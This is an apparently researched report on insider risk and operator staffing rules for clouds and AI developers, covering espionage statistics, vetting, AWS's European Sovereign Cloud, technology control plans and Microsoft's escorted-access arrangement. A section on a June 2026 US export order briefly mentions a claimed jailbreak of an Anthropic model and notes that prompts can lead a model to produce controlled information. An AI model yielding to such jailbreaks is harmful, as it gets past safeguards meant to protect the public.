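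Vetting has also caught insiders. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. In October 1995 he failed a routine polygraph, which led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and they arrested him in November 1996. Repeat vetting seems to have ended his spying sooner, but he had already given Russia the names of the CIA trainees he had worked with.

### When insiders turn

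Jaros and colleagues found evidence that 9 of their 83 offenders had sought a particular job to take material. They conclude that the overwhelming majority turned after they joined. CPNI's figure of 6% is consistent with this.

These shares are probably too low, because planted insiders, whom a foreign service has picked and coached, should be harder to catch than people who improvise. Herbig describes several, including Kendall Myers, a Washington academic. Cuban intelligence recruited him and told him to find work that would give him access to classified information. He got a job at the State Department, where he held a Top Secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for 30 years. But even if planted insiders are three times as common as the data suggest, most insiders still had no plan to do harm when their employer vetted them.

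The time between hiring and harm affects how often an employer should review its staff. CPNI found that about 60% of the insiders it studied had been with their organisation for less than five years, so most would have done their harm before the ten-year review of a British Security Check clearance. Among Americans who began spying since 1990, half were 40 or older when they started.

In those years, 20 of the 83 defence offenders had a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, that helped them decide to offend. Twenty-one told a friend, colleague or relative what they were doing. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Jaros and colleagues took all of this from public sources, which rarely record a colleague's unspoken doubts, so the true figures may be higher. But people also tend to remember warning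 signs more readily after an arrest, which could inflate the figures.

Adjudicators' criteria did less well. All 83 people had behaved in ways that matched at least one American guideline, but the matching behaviour was often the crime itself. For example, 81 had broken the rules for protecting information. Money was the most common motive, with 40 people, but only 21 showed any of the behaviour listed in the financial guideline. Jaros and colleagues put this down to greed, which a credit report does not show, rather than debt.

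Employers can act on warning signs that appear after hiring only if they keep looking for them. The Swedish National Audit Office examined the country's defence procurement agency, its prison service and an agency that provides legal and financial services to the state. According to Holmgren's summary of the audit, follow-up vetting interviews were rare at all three and tended to neglect personal finances. *Serious shortcomings in government agencies' work on preventing infiltration* (2026), the audit report, recommends systematic follow-up interviews with everyone in a classified post. A cloud provider that vets its operators only once, at hiring, would have the same weakness.

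### Citizenship, birthplace and foreign ties

Herbig's study counted only citizens, so the fact that a citizenship rule for operators would have excluded none of its 209 people is not evidence against such rules. Testing a rule like this would require knowing how often foreigners with equivalent access abuse that access. The United States almost never gives foreigners security clearances, so there is hardly anyone to count.

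Naturalised citizens made up 34% of offenders who began since 1990, but something like 5% to 9% of adult American citizens over the same period. Per head, they appear in the data roughly five to ten times as often as citizens born in the United States. Among the 83 defence cases, they make up 30% of those whose origin is known. The other 26 have no recorded origin, and reporters are perhaps less likely to mention a birthplace in the United States. If all 26 were native-born, the share would drop to 20%.

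The largest count by birthplace comes from a 2021 analysis by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He identified 1,485 people who spied or committed related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born and 12 were of unknown origin. Immigrants were about an eighth of the population, so they were more than ten times as likely as native-born people to appear on the list. The finding conflicts with the institute's general support for freer immigration, which is some reason to trust it.

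Applying these ratios to a team of cloud engineers would still be a mistake, because both counts include crimes that need no inside access. Nowrasteh includes illegal exports of weapons and technology, and Mexico is among the most common countries of birth on his list, presumably because of gun smuggling. Herbig's recent group includes 15 people whose only offences were acting as an unregistered foreign agent or breaking export controls, compared with three in the earliest group. One naturalised citizen, John Yai, ran small businesses in Los Angeles and sent North Korea publicly available information, so his case is weak evidence of how a vetted engineer born in Seoul would behave.

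Uneven scrutiny may inflate the ratio further. If counterintelligence officers watch people with foreign ties more closely, they will catch more offenders in that group, even if everyone offends at the same rate. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

However, part of the difference is probably real. Herbig found that divided loyalty was a motive for 17 of the 23 naturalised offenders since 1990, and for 13 of the 44 born in the United States. Foreign intelligence services look for recruits among people with ties to their country. Foreign birth seems to make a very small risk somewhat larger, but still very small.

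Naturalisation is therefore a crude basis for exclusion. A ban on naturalised citizens would have removed only 23 of the 67 recent offenders, while shutting out millions of loyal people. A person's country of birth also doesn't reliably indicate which country they might spy for. The Kia brothers, Swedish citizens born in Iran, spied for Russia.

Specific foreign ties are a better guide to insider risk than birthplace, and vetting can examine them. Thirty-nine of the 67 recent offenders had business or professional connections abroad, and 19 of those 39 were born in the United States. A citizenship or birthplace rule would have missed all 19, but an investigator following the foreign influence guideline might have asked about their connections. Many loyal people have such connections too, so finding them is only a reason to ask more questions.

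The American data contain few cases of foreign states coercing individuals, although that risk is one of the main arguments for local staff. Coercion played some part in 11 of the 209 cases and has not been anyone's sole or main motive since 1980. Herbig's explanation is that the Soviet bloc no longer held relatives it could threaten, and that homosexuality lost much of its power as material for blackmail. FOI likewise found no European case in which an intelligence service used drug or alcohol problems for blackmail.

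Coercion is more visible nearer to Russia. Røseth told Science Norway that many people in Ukraine cooperate under duress, either because they have family in Russia or because handlers trick them into a first act and then use it against them. The American figures mostly describe people who live in the United States, out of reach of foreign police. An engineer who lives in the country applying the pressure is in a much weaker position. A location rule excludes such engineers, but the case for excluding them can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the espionage data.

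### What would have stopped the technical insiders

Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems or wrote software for American security agencies. All three were American citizens who worked in the United States and held high security clearances, so a rule requiring vetted local staff would not have excluded them.

Snowden was a systems administrator for contractors to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret files. Prosecutors charged him that June with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia ever since and has not stood trial.

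Better vetting might have stopped Snowden. A federal review, reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2013, found that the investigators who re-examined him in 2011 had not properly checked his account of an earlier security violation. But even if they had, they would have needed to infer from it what he would do later. The NSA's response focused on access. Its director told Congress that the agency would introduce dual authorisation, requiring two people for certain actions by system administrators. That would probably have helped more, because Snowden's job allowed him to copy files alone.

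Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. He joined in 2010, fell out with a colleague and his managers, and in April 2016 copied a large part of the agency's collection of these tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish a year later. The first jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, partly for possessing images of child abuse.

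His managers knew about the quarrel and had removed some of his administrator rights, but he regained access. A CIA task force reported in 2017 that staff shared administrator passwords, and that the agency did not effectively control removable media and had not separated its most sensitive tools from the rest. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the material. Separate accounts and the prompt, complete removal of his rights would have addressed the risk directly, whereas stopping him through vetting at entry would have required predicting a feud six years ahead.

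In Teixeira's case, the people around him failed to report him promptly. He maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and from 2022 he posted secret documents to an online chat group. He pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years. His supervisors had seen him reading intelligence unrelated to his work and had told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of them deliberately withheld the full story from security officials, and that prompt reporting would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

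A good investigator might also have hesitated before clearing Teixeira. His school had suspended him over remarks about weapons, and the police had refused him a firearms permit. Of the three cases, his best supports stricter vetting.

Problems with access often arise when someone leaves a job. Brian Orr was a civilian computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, with a Top Secret clearance for work on the network that controls military satellites. When the Air Force withdrew his access in 2011, he retired and took technical data that could have helped someone disrupt the network. He sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese representative, and he pleaded guilty to keeping stolen government property, Herbig reports. Orr had passed his vetting, and the security gap was in the controls on what he could take with him.

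The case of the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter is a closer comparison for cloud operators. In 2015 both pleaded guilty to computer and fraud offences, including unauthorised access to State Department systems while Sohaib worked there as a contractor. Both went to prison, and a company that hosted data for more than 45 federal agencies later hired them.

The company dismissed the brothers in February 2025. According to an indictment that the Justice Department announced that December, Muneeb deleted about 96 government databases within roughly an hour of the dismissal, then asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. These are allegations, but the 2015 convictions are a matter of record. Acting on an ordinary criminal records check would have kept the brothers away from the databases, without any need for an intelligence service's files. This is therefore the clearest case here for basic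 vetting. If the indictment is right, closing all their accounts before telling them they were dismissed would also have prevented the deletions.

North Korea's remote workers get around staff rules by taking software and IT jobs at Western companies under false identities. They do this mainly to earn money for their government, but some have also stolen data. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. She had pleaded guilty to a scheme that used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and placed workers at more than 300 companies. The companies mailed laptops to her home, where she kept them switched on so that the workers could control them from abroad.

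Each of those workers appeared to be an American citizen in the United States. An employer that checked citizenship from scanned documents and location from a laptop's network address would have found nothing wrong. Fingerprints and a face-to-face interview would have exposed most of them, and requiring them to work in the provider's own building would have ended the arrangement.

An identity check can fail if the person who passes it gives the work to somebody else. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American citizen in Maryland, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a fraud of this kind. A contractor verified his citizenship and assigned him to a software project for the Federal Aviation Administration. He then let a man in Shenyang, China, log in to his laptop and do the work.

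## Rules on the citizenship and residence of cloud operators

Vong's employer verified his citizenship, but a man in China did his work. A citizenship or residence rule therefore needs to define clearly who may operate the system, and it needs controls that keep everyone else from logging in. AWS has described both the definition and the controls for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 as a separate cloud with its own accounts, billing and identity systems.

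### What AWS reserves for staff in Europe

AWS (2025) makes the rule binding in an addendum to the customer contract, guaranteeing that only its European staff will run the services and the computing infrastructure, answer support requests, and control the systems that hold customers' content. To count as European staff, people must work for an AWS company registered in the EU, be in the EU while working, and be EU residents or citizens.

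Operators of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud can be either residents or citizens of the EU. An American engineer who lives in Munich qualifies, and so would a Spanish citizen who lives in Seattle, if she joined the payroll of an EU subsidiary and flew in to do the work. InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that sceptics expect AWS to get around the rule by sending American employees to Europe temporarily. AWS would breach its contract if it let them operate the cloud, because an American on a business trip is neither a resident nor a citizen.

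AWS also states in the addendum that staff outside the EU have no technical means of reaching customers' content. InfoQ provides some support for this by quoting a US-based AWS engineer who wrote on Hacker News that they could see nothing that happens in the European cloud, even in the service their own team develops. This is only one person's account, but the engineer was complaining about the inconvenience, which makes the post more believable than advertising. If it is right, a government cannot get a European customer's records by pressuring a US-based engineer to log in, though such engineers still write code that runs in the European cloud.

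### The move from residents to citizens

Before the launch, Amazon announced that it would add EU citizenship to its hiring requirements for people with day-to-day control of the cloud. That group includes technical support staff, customer service staff and staff with access to data centres. The company said it wanted to ensure that all operators have "enduring ties to the EU". It also said it was copying a common hiring practice of EU institutions and governments, and responding to what customers wanted.

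The change already applies to new hires. Amazon's *DevOPS/Systems Engineer, Managed Operations*, a job advert from before the launch, and AWS's *Software Engineer*, an advert from after it, both require candidates to be nationals of an EU member state and to live in the EU. Among existing staff, the change was still under way in June 2026, when AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* described the move to citizens as gradual and gave no completion date. Amazon has promised other jobs to employees who do not qualify.

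The December 2025 addendum also lacks the citizenship rule and allows residents indefinitely. A customer who wants only EU citizens to operate its systems would have to negotiate for that.

Requiring citizenship offers some protection that requiring residence alone does not. A resident whose permit depends on his job may leave Europe when the job ends, and European courts then lose most of their power over him. Citizenship can also protect an operator from foreign pressure. Germany, for example, does not extradite its own citizens to countries outside the EU, so an American prosecutor has less leverage over a German operator in Munich than over a Canadian colleague there.

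But people with "enduring ties" to Europe can also have enduring ties elsewhere. AWS requires applicants to have an EU nationality but does not ask them to give up any other, so a French-American dual citizen passes while still owing duties under American law. Someone who became an Irish citizen last year also passes, despite having the same relatives abroad as before. The records of convicted spies suggest that specific foreign ties indicate risk better than citizenship does, so requiring operators to be EU citizens rather than just residents probably reduces risk much less than the original decision to keep operators in Europe.

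### Vetting by the employer

The operators of the European Sovereign Cloud do not need a government security clearance, and neither of the two European adverts mentions one. AWS promises in its security annex to investigate each employee's background in a way that is "reasonable and appropriate" for the position and level of access, where the law permits and as far as authorities make the information available. AWS therefore decides how thorough the investigation is, and it can use only the limited records open to a private employer.

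AWS hires security-cleared operators when the work requires it. Amazon's *Data Center Technician*, an advert for a post in the United States, requires an American citizen who already holds a TS/SCI clearance (Top Secret, with access to specially restricted intelligence) with a polygraph. A government has therefore examined the finances, friends and foreign contacts of a technician who replaces faulty hardware, whereas a European engineer who can stop a ministry's database may have passed only an employer's check.

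The outside supervision that AWS describes also does not include vetting individual operators. An advisory board may give opinions on the criteria for choosing operators, but AWS lists only two of the board's five members as independent of Amazon. AWS has a cooperation agreement with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), whose priorities are governance, technical separation and data flows. A public body would be wrong to assume that a state has vetted AWS's local staff, and should check whether one has vetted the staff of any other provider.

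### The emergency copy of the source code

A European operator can restart a failing service, but fixing it may require changes to code that AWS's global teams write. Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* (2026) says that in extreme circumstances, such as a loss of communications with the rest of the world, authorised EU-resident employees can use a replica of the source code they need to maintain the services. The contract also states that AWS has designed the cloud to run "independently and indefinitely", with staff who know how to run it that way.

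The replica reduces Europe's dependence on the parent company. If the US government ordered AWS to stop sending updates, engineers in Germany would still have a copy of the code to use for repairs. It is uncertain how well they could make those repairs, because the cloud opened with more than 90 services and people who normally operate software would have to find and fix faults in code that others wrote. A public drill in which the European staff repaired a serious fault using only the replica would be good evidence that they can.

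The copy also creates a small security risk, since a disloyal employee with access to it could search the code for flaws. Limiting access to exceptional cases reduces that risk, if AWS enforces the limit.

### Staffing clauses in France, the EU and Australia

Public authorities write their own staffing rules, and most of them are less strict about citizenship than AWS's adverts.

France certifies clouds for sensitive data under a scheme called SecNumCloud. The current rulebook, version 3.2, is *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) by ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. This version mainly added protection against non-European law. According to DC2S's *How to host a SecNumCloud infrastructure in a data center*, providers must keep customer data in the EU and administer and supervise the service from there. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding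 security standards* describes further conditions on the provider's structure and shareholders. As these sources describe them, the rules restrict where administrators work but not their citizenship.

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which it uses to score bids for its own contracts, also concerns location. arc42's *EU CSF* lists the current version as 1.2.1, from October 2025, with guidance added in June 2026. EuroStack (2025), a campaign for European-controlled digital infrastructure, quotes the framework's clause that support should be "delivered from within the EU and subject exclusively to EU legal frameworks". An American citizen who answers support calls in Munich may not meet the second condition, because she still owes American taxes and must obey American sanctions. A strict assessor could mark her employer down for this, while a more lenient one would consider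 only where she works and who employs her.

A provider that fails the clause loses points but is not necessarily excluded. EuroStack proposes a stricter rule, under which a provider would earn points only if 100% of its staff with privileged access met a set of "human firewall" criteria.

Australia's rule depends on the information a system holds. ASD's Information Security Manual, which Australian government bodies follow, bars foreign nationals from privileged access to systems that hold material marked for Australian eyes only. For a wider marking, Australian Government Access Only, it makes an exception for foreign nationals on secondment to the Australian government. Neither rule covers systems without such material, so the citizenship requirement applies only where a leak to another state would do the most damage, and agencies have a much larger pool of staff for their other systems.

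| Text | Where operators work | Citizenship | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS contract | In the EU | EU citizenship or EU residence | Binding on AWS |
| AWS job adverts | In the EU | EU citizenship | Hiring policy, which AWS can change |
| SecNumCloud 3.2 | In the EU | The rules on place and ownership do not depend on it | Condition of certification |
| Commission framework | In the EU | Absent from the support clause | Points in a tender |
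| Proposed EU cloud act, level 3 | In the EU | EU citizenship | Not yet law |
| Australian manual | A separate question | Australian, with an exception for some secondees | Only for systems with restricted markings |

Some companies apply citizenship rules to directors. Shepherd (2026), in *Workday to spin up new EU entity to safeguard Sovereign Cloud service*, reports that Workday, an American maker of personnel and finance software, plans to set up an Irish company to operate its European service, with a board of Workday executives who are EU citizens. Such a board might refuse an instruction from the American parent, but its members' citizenship does not determine who can log in to the servers.

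### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

All these rules apply to people who run systems, and providers had months or years to prepare for them. In June 2026 the American government imposed a much broader nationality rule without notice.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, received a letter on 12 June from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. According to Just Security, the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to export or transfer two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any country or any foreign person, including those inside the United States. US export rules generally do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) uses the broader term "foreign national" and says that the order covered the company's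 own foreign employees.

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access and that it could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown late that same night. Other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Foreign employees also lost access, presumably including some who had helped build the models. The order could at least be applied to staff, because American employers must check each employee's right to work and therefore know roughly who is a citizen. Companies that sell subscriptions online usually do not know this about their customers.

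The government gave few reasons. Anthropic said the letter contained no details and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* relays an Axios report in which an official said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Relations were already bad because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March.

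An American official confirmed the letter in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig likewise wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June after about two weeks of negotiation. It did this after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026), so customers were without the models for at least 18 days.

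The episode is poor evidence about insider risk, because none of the reasons made public concerned an employee and a jailbreak works equally well whatever the user's nationality. It is better evidence of how a sudden nationality rule harms a company that has not planned for one. The decision of 30 June covered only those two models, so the department could send a similar letter about the next model.

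The order also revived an older worry about foreign employees' access to AI. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI developers from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

### Technology control plans

The deemed-export rule, one of the export rules under which American manufacturers screen their foreign engineers, sounds almost as severe as the Anthropic order. It treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality. If a French engineer opens a controlled file in Texas, the law treats her employer as having exported it to France.

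Companies manage staff access through a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see what and under which conditions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A Just Security article argues that AI developers should adopt such plans instead of excluding foreigners, and that the depth of vetting should depend on what an employee can access.

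Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists. Employees who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model helps with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, would also answer the questions about foreign contacts that weapons companies ask. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the heaviest checks, including continuous vetting.

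A plan for an AI developer also needs different logs from a plan for an aircraft factory, which can record who opened which drawing. The developer has to record employees' prompts and the model's answers, because the right prompt can lead the model to produce controlled information that no file contains.

The grading would transfer easily to cloud operators. A technician who swaps encrypted disks could get the lightest check, and an administrator who can open a live session on a customer's machine the heaviest.

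Nationality still matters under a technology control plan. American rules allow companies to release some controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for citizens of China. A company must apply for a licence for each Chinese employee who needs controlled material, submit a résumé that officials assess for the risk of diversion, and keep the employee off the work until officials decide. The policy is to refuse these applications when they cover technical data about weapons, so a developer would probably have to keep Chinese citizens off tests designed to extract such data from a model. In practice, the proposal combines a nationality bar for a few tasks with individual assessment for the rest.

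Decades of use show that companies can operate under these plans, but not how many leaks the plans prevent, and Just Security gives no figures on that.

### The case for a plain nationality bar

The public knows of the proposed bar on foreign employees only from press reports, but an official might understandably prefer it.

Citizenship is much easier to check than personal contacts. A private employer is unlikely to discover that a candidate's former professor reports to an intelligence service, and California's law on background reports makes it risky even to try. A coached agent can give reassuring answers about his contacts, but he would need years to become a citizen or a forged identity to pass as one. A fixed rule is also harder to bend. If a company can judge each case individually, its managers will be tempted to approve a brilliant researcher they badly want to hire.

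Another reason for citizenship rules is that foreign citizens may have legal duties to their home government. They may have to go home to renew a document or look after a parent, and the government can make demands of them there. Individual screening assesses this exposure on the day of the interview, but the exposure can change the following year.

Finally, the possible loss is very large. Nobody can recover stolen weights, so a supporter of the bar could accept that it excludes thousands of loyal people for each spy it stops.

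The main objection to a citizenship requirement is that most of the known insiders, including Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira, would have met it. It would also not exclude naturalised citizens and dual nationals, whose foreign ties may be as strong as those of the foreign nationals it keeps out.

The effect of a citizenship bar depends largely on how many jobs it covers. A large AI developer might have a few dozen people who can copy the weights of its best model, and it could probably fill those jobs with citizens at a tolerable cost. The June order applied even to people who only used the models. A bar that broad removes a large part of the research staff, who take years of knowledge with them. Just Security points out that China is the main alternative destination for these researchers and actively recruits them. If a bar leads a researcher to move from San Francisco to Beijing, the Chinese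 government gains more than it would have from most attempts at recruitment.

### What the rules cost

The best public figure on repair times comes from the AWS engineer quoted by InfoQ. Problems that the team would normally fix "in a day or two can take a month", roughly 15 to 30 times as long, because the engineer has to "play telephone" with a colleague in the European cloud who looks at the fault and describes it. One person's estimate is weak evidence, and it probably refers to difficult faults that need the original developers. An operator in Germany can presumably restart a crashed server without this delay.

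AWS designed its consultation with global specialists to shorten repairs, and in practice it seems to do so. Repairs are still delayed because the data and the operators stay in Europe. Replacing residents with citizens should not lengthen the delay much, unless AWS loses people it cannot easily replace.

Night cover is a more predictable cost. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 of them. Keeping one desk staffed at all hours therefore takes about five people, or ten if sensitive actions need dual authorisation. A global provider can divide the hours between offices in, say, Seattle, Dublin and Sydney, so that each works during the day. Time zones in the mainland EU differ by at most two hours, so a European cloud needs people who work or are on call at night.

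AWS uses on-call rotas, which are cheaper than night shifts, and its *Software Engineer* advert lists "24x7 on-call responsibility" as part of the job. If each of the 90 or so services had its own rota of six engineers, AWS would need about 540 people for the rotas alone. Teams can share a rota, but then the engineer called at night may not know the failing service well. Amazon expects its investment to support an average of 2,800 full-time jobs a year in Germany, but that is an estimate of the economic effect, not a count of the cloud's operators.

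Customers also have fewer services to choose from. The AWS European cloud launched with less than half as many as the company's global cloud, which offers more than 200, although staffing is unlikely to be the only reason.

The location rule shrinks the pool of specialists far more than the citizenship rule does. It excludes every engineer outside the EU, including most of the people who wrote the software. The citizenship rule then excludes only non-EU citizens who live in the EU, who are about 6% or 7% of the population but probably a larger share of cloud engineers. Requiring a government clearance as well would shrink the pool further and make each new operator wait months.

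Citizenship matters much more for AI developers in the United States. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A rule barring non-citizens would exclude a smaller share, because many of these researchers have become American citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. No company publishes a figure for its own staff.

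China is the largest source of this talent. The think tank MacroPolo, in a count that Just Security also cites, found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. By the same count, 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. Licences are hardest to get for these researchers, so even a careful technology control plan would noticeably affect American laboratories.

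The US Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to favour citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A cloud provider could therefore break the law by adopting a citizens-only policy on its own initiative, even if the same policy would be legal when a government contract required it. Employers can also break the law in how they apply export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department concluded that the company's export checks had placed unlawful demands on permanent residents. People on temporary work visas, who include many foreign AI researchers, have much less protection under the Act.

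EU free-movement law generally prevents a private employer in Germany from rejecting a Polish applicant for not being German. A rule that admits all EU citizens avoids that problem, so a provider can adopt one more easily than a rule that admits a single nationality. Such a rule would still exclude an Indian engineer who has lived in Munich for ten years, and the legality of that exclusion depends on national law and on how well the employer can justify the requirement. Amazon says it copies the practice of EU institutions and governments, which are public employers. A private company may find the same exclusion harder to defend in court.

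## When vetted staff supervise foreign engineers

A provider that cannot find enough citizens, or does not want to pay for them, has the cheaper option of letting a foreign specialist work out the repair while a vetted citizen types the commands. This is a form of escorted access, in which a vetted person supervises an unvetted or foreign specialist or carries out the specialist's instructions. Microsoft maintained cloud systems for the US Defense Department this way for nearly a decade, with some of the engineers in China. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, revealed the arrangement in July 2025 after interviewing a serving escort and several people who had helped to build the system.

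### Why Microsoft used escorts

The Defense Department allows only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to work with its most sensitive cloud data. Its cloud security requirements add that "No Foreign persons may have such access". The escorts worked on systems at the department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold unclassified material, some of which directly supports military operations. Both ProPublica and the department's own IT agency describe the systems as unclassified, although DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* refers to "classified networks".

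The rule was awkward for Microsoft because many of its engineers work in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, a senior program manager whose job was to reassure officials, told ProPublica that the department suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. He said he rejected the idea because the labour costs would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. Using escorts instead was "the path of least resistance".

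Crowley also questioned why the risk from foreign engineers should be treated differently in the cloud than in other products. A federal official he once asked could not say that only US citizens had written the code in products from other suppliers such as IBM. The argument has some force, since government systems run foreign developers' code no matter who types the commands. But a supplier can test a software release for weeks before a customer installs it, whereas a command in a live session takes effect immediately.

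Microsoft began using escorts around 2016 and hired them through contractors, first Lockheed Martin and later staffing companies. A project manager on the early contract doubted that the pay would attract people with the "right eyes" for the job. In January 2025 Insight Global, one of the staffing companies, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour, or about $37,000 a year full-time. The advert required a Secret clearance but listed specific technical skills as "highly preferred" and "nice to have". An escort then working for Insight Global said that people got the jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". Insight Global replied that it assesses candidates' technical skills at interview and trains them.

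### One support request

Suppose a service in the Pentagon's cloud keeps crashing. A Microsoft engineer in China who knows the service files a ticket to fix it. According to Microsoft, an employee in the United States reviews such requests through an internal process called Lockbox. An escort in the United States then picks up the ticket, and the two meet in a video call on Microsoft Teams.

The engineer says she needs to install a fix and sends the escort a script called "fix_servers.sh". The escort pastes it into the federal system and runs it. The file name comes from Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system. He told ProPublica that if such a script did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea", although he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

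Suppose the script has 200 lines, of which 199 repair the service and one creates an account for an outsider. The escort can see that no passwords or personal records have appeared on the screen, and Erickson says that preventing this is the main purpose of escorts. But he cannot tell that one line does not belong in the repair. His clearance makes him less likely to write such a line himself, but it does not help him recognize one that somebody else wrote, so even a loyal escort would paste the script.

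The escort makes some attacks harder. The engineer cannot browse the system freely, and if she asks for something obviously unrelated to the repair, the escort can end the session and file a report. Erickson said the arrangement provides "a recording and a witness", which might deter an engineer who fears exposure. The serving escort was confident that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it did damage.

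Even an expert escort could not stop a foreign engineer from learning how the system works, because the engineer needs that knowledge to diagnose faults. The engineer could then describe the system to an intelligence service without ever sending a harmful command. People involved in the programme told ProPublica that foreign engineers saw detailed information about the federal cloud that hackers could use.

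The serving escort complained that the tasks varied too widely for anyone to learn them all on the job. Lack of time was probably not the escorts' main difficulty. Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. At 600 a month, for example, each escort would have had about 12, or roughly one every two working days. The full workload could have been heavier, because they may also have escorted engineers in other countries.

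### What Microsoft and the Pentagon's IT agency replied

Microsoft told ProPublica that its global staff "have no direct access to customer data or customer systems". It said that escorts have the appropriate clearances and receive training in protecting data, preventing harm and using specific commands. It also cited Lockbox and automated code reviews as safeguards. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the programme, added that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and judged the remaining risk "minimal".

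The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Defense Department's IT, at first could not find anyone who had heard of digital escorts. It later confirmed that the department uses them in "select unclassified environments" to diagnose difficult problems. Like Microsoft, DISA said the experts have no hands-on access and only advise authorised administrators, who perform the tasks.

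The claim about direct access is accurate only in the sense that the escort, not the engineer, types the commands. An escort who pastes in whatever he receives without evaluating it gives the engineer much the same power as a login would. Of Microsoft's other safeguards, automated code review seems the most likely to stop a harmful line before it runs, but Microsoft did not say whether this review covers scripts that an engineer sends during a session. It also declined to explain how Lockbox works. Logs are useful mainly for investigating a harmful command after it has run.

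ProPublica therefore showed that sensitive systems were exposed, but not that anyone had compromised them. It wrote that it is difficult to know whether an escorted engineer has ever carried out an attack. Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department in 2023, but the federal board that investigated blamed other security lapses at Microsoft and did not mention escorts in its report.

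The exposure was still serious. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese intelligence service could place its own officer in one of these jobs or question the engineers already doing them. He thought any Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security forces. Microsoft could reduce that risk only by moving the work elsewhere or having someone competent check it.

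ProPublica reported later in July 2025 that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement outside the Pentagon, in its Government Community Cloud, which serves parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Google said that its public-sector business had no escort programme and that staff on its sensitive systems met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. AWS and Oracle said that they did not use staff or support in China for federal customers, but did not say whether they used engineers in other countries.

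### Why nobody in government objected

Microsoft says it told the government about escorts, which is true in a narrow sense. ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA on 28 February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft explained that a screened operator accompanies any "non-screened personnel" who need access to its government cloud.

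An official could easily have taken that to mean a new American employee whose background check was still in progress. Microsoft did not mention that unscreened staff included foreign citizens working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The plan did not mention China. Microsoft told ProPublica that its plans had used similar wording for years.

DISA reviewed the plan and accepted it. The department did not answer when ProPublica asked whether anyone at DISA had understood that engineers in China would support its cloud. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, had not known about the escorts and blamed a failure to ask the supplier "the perfect question". If Crowley's account is right, some officials had asked a decade earlier who at Microsoft would be working "behind the curtain", but what they learned seems not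 to have reached their successors.

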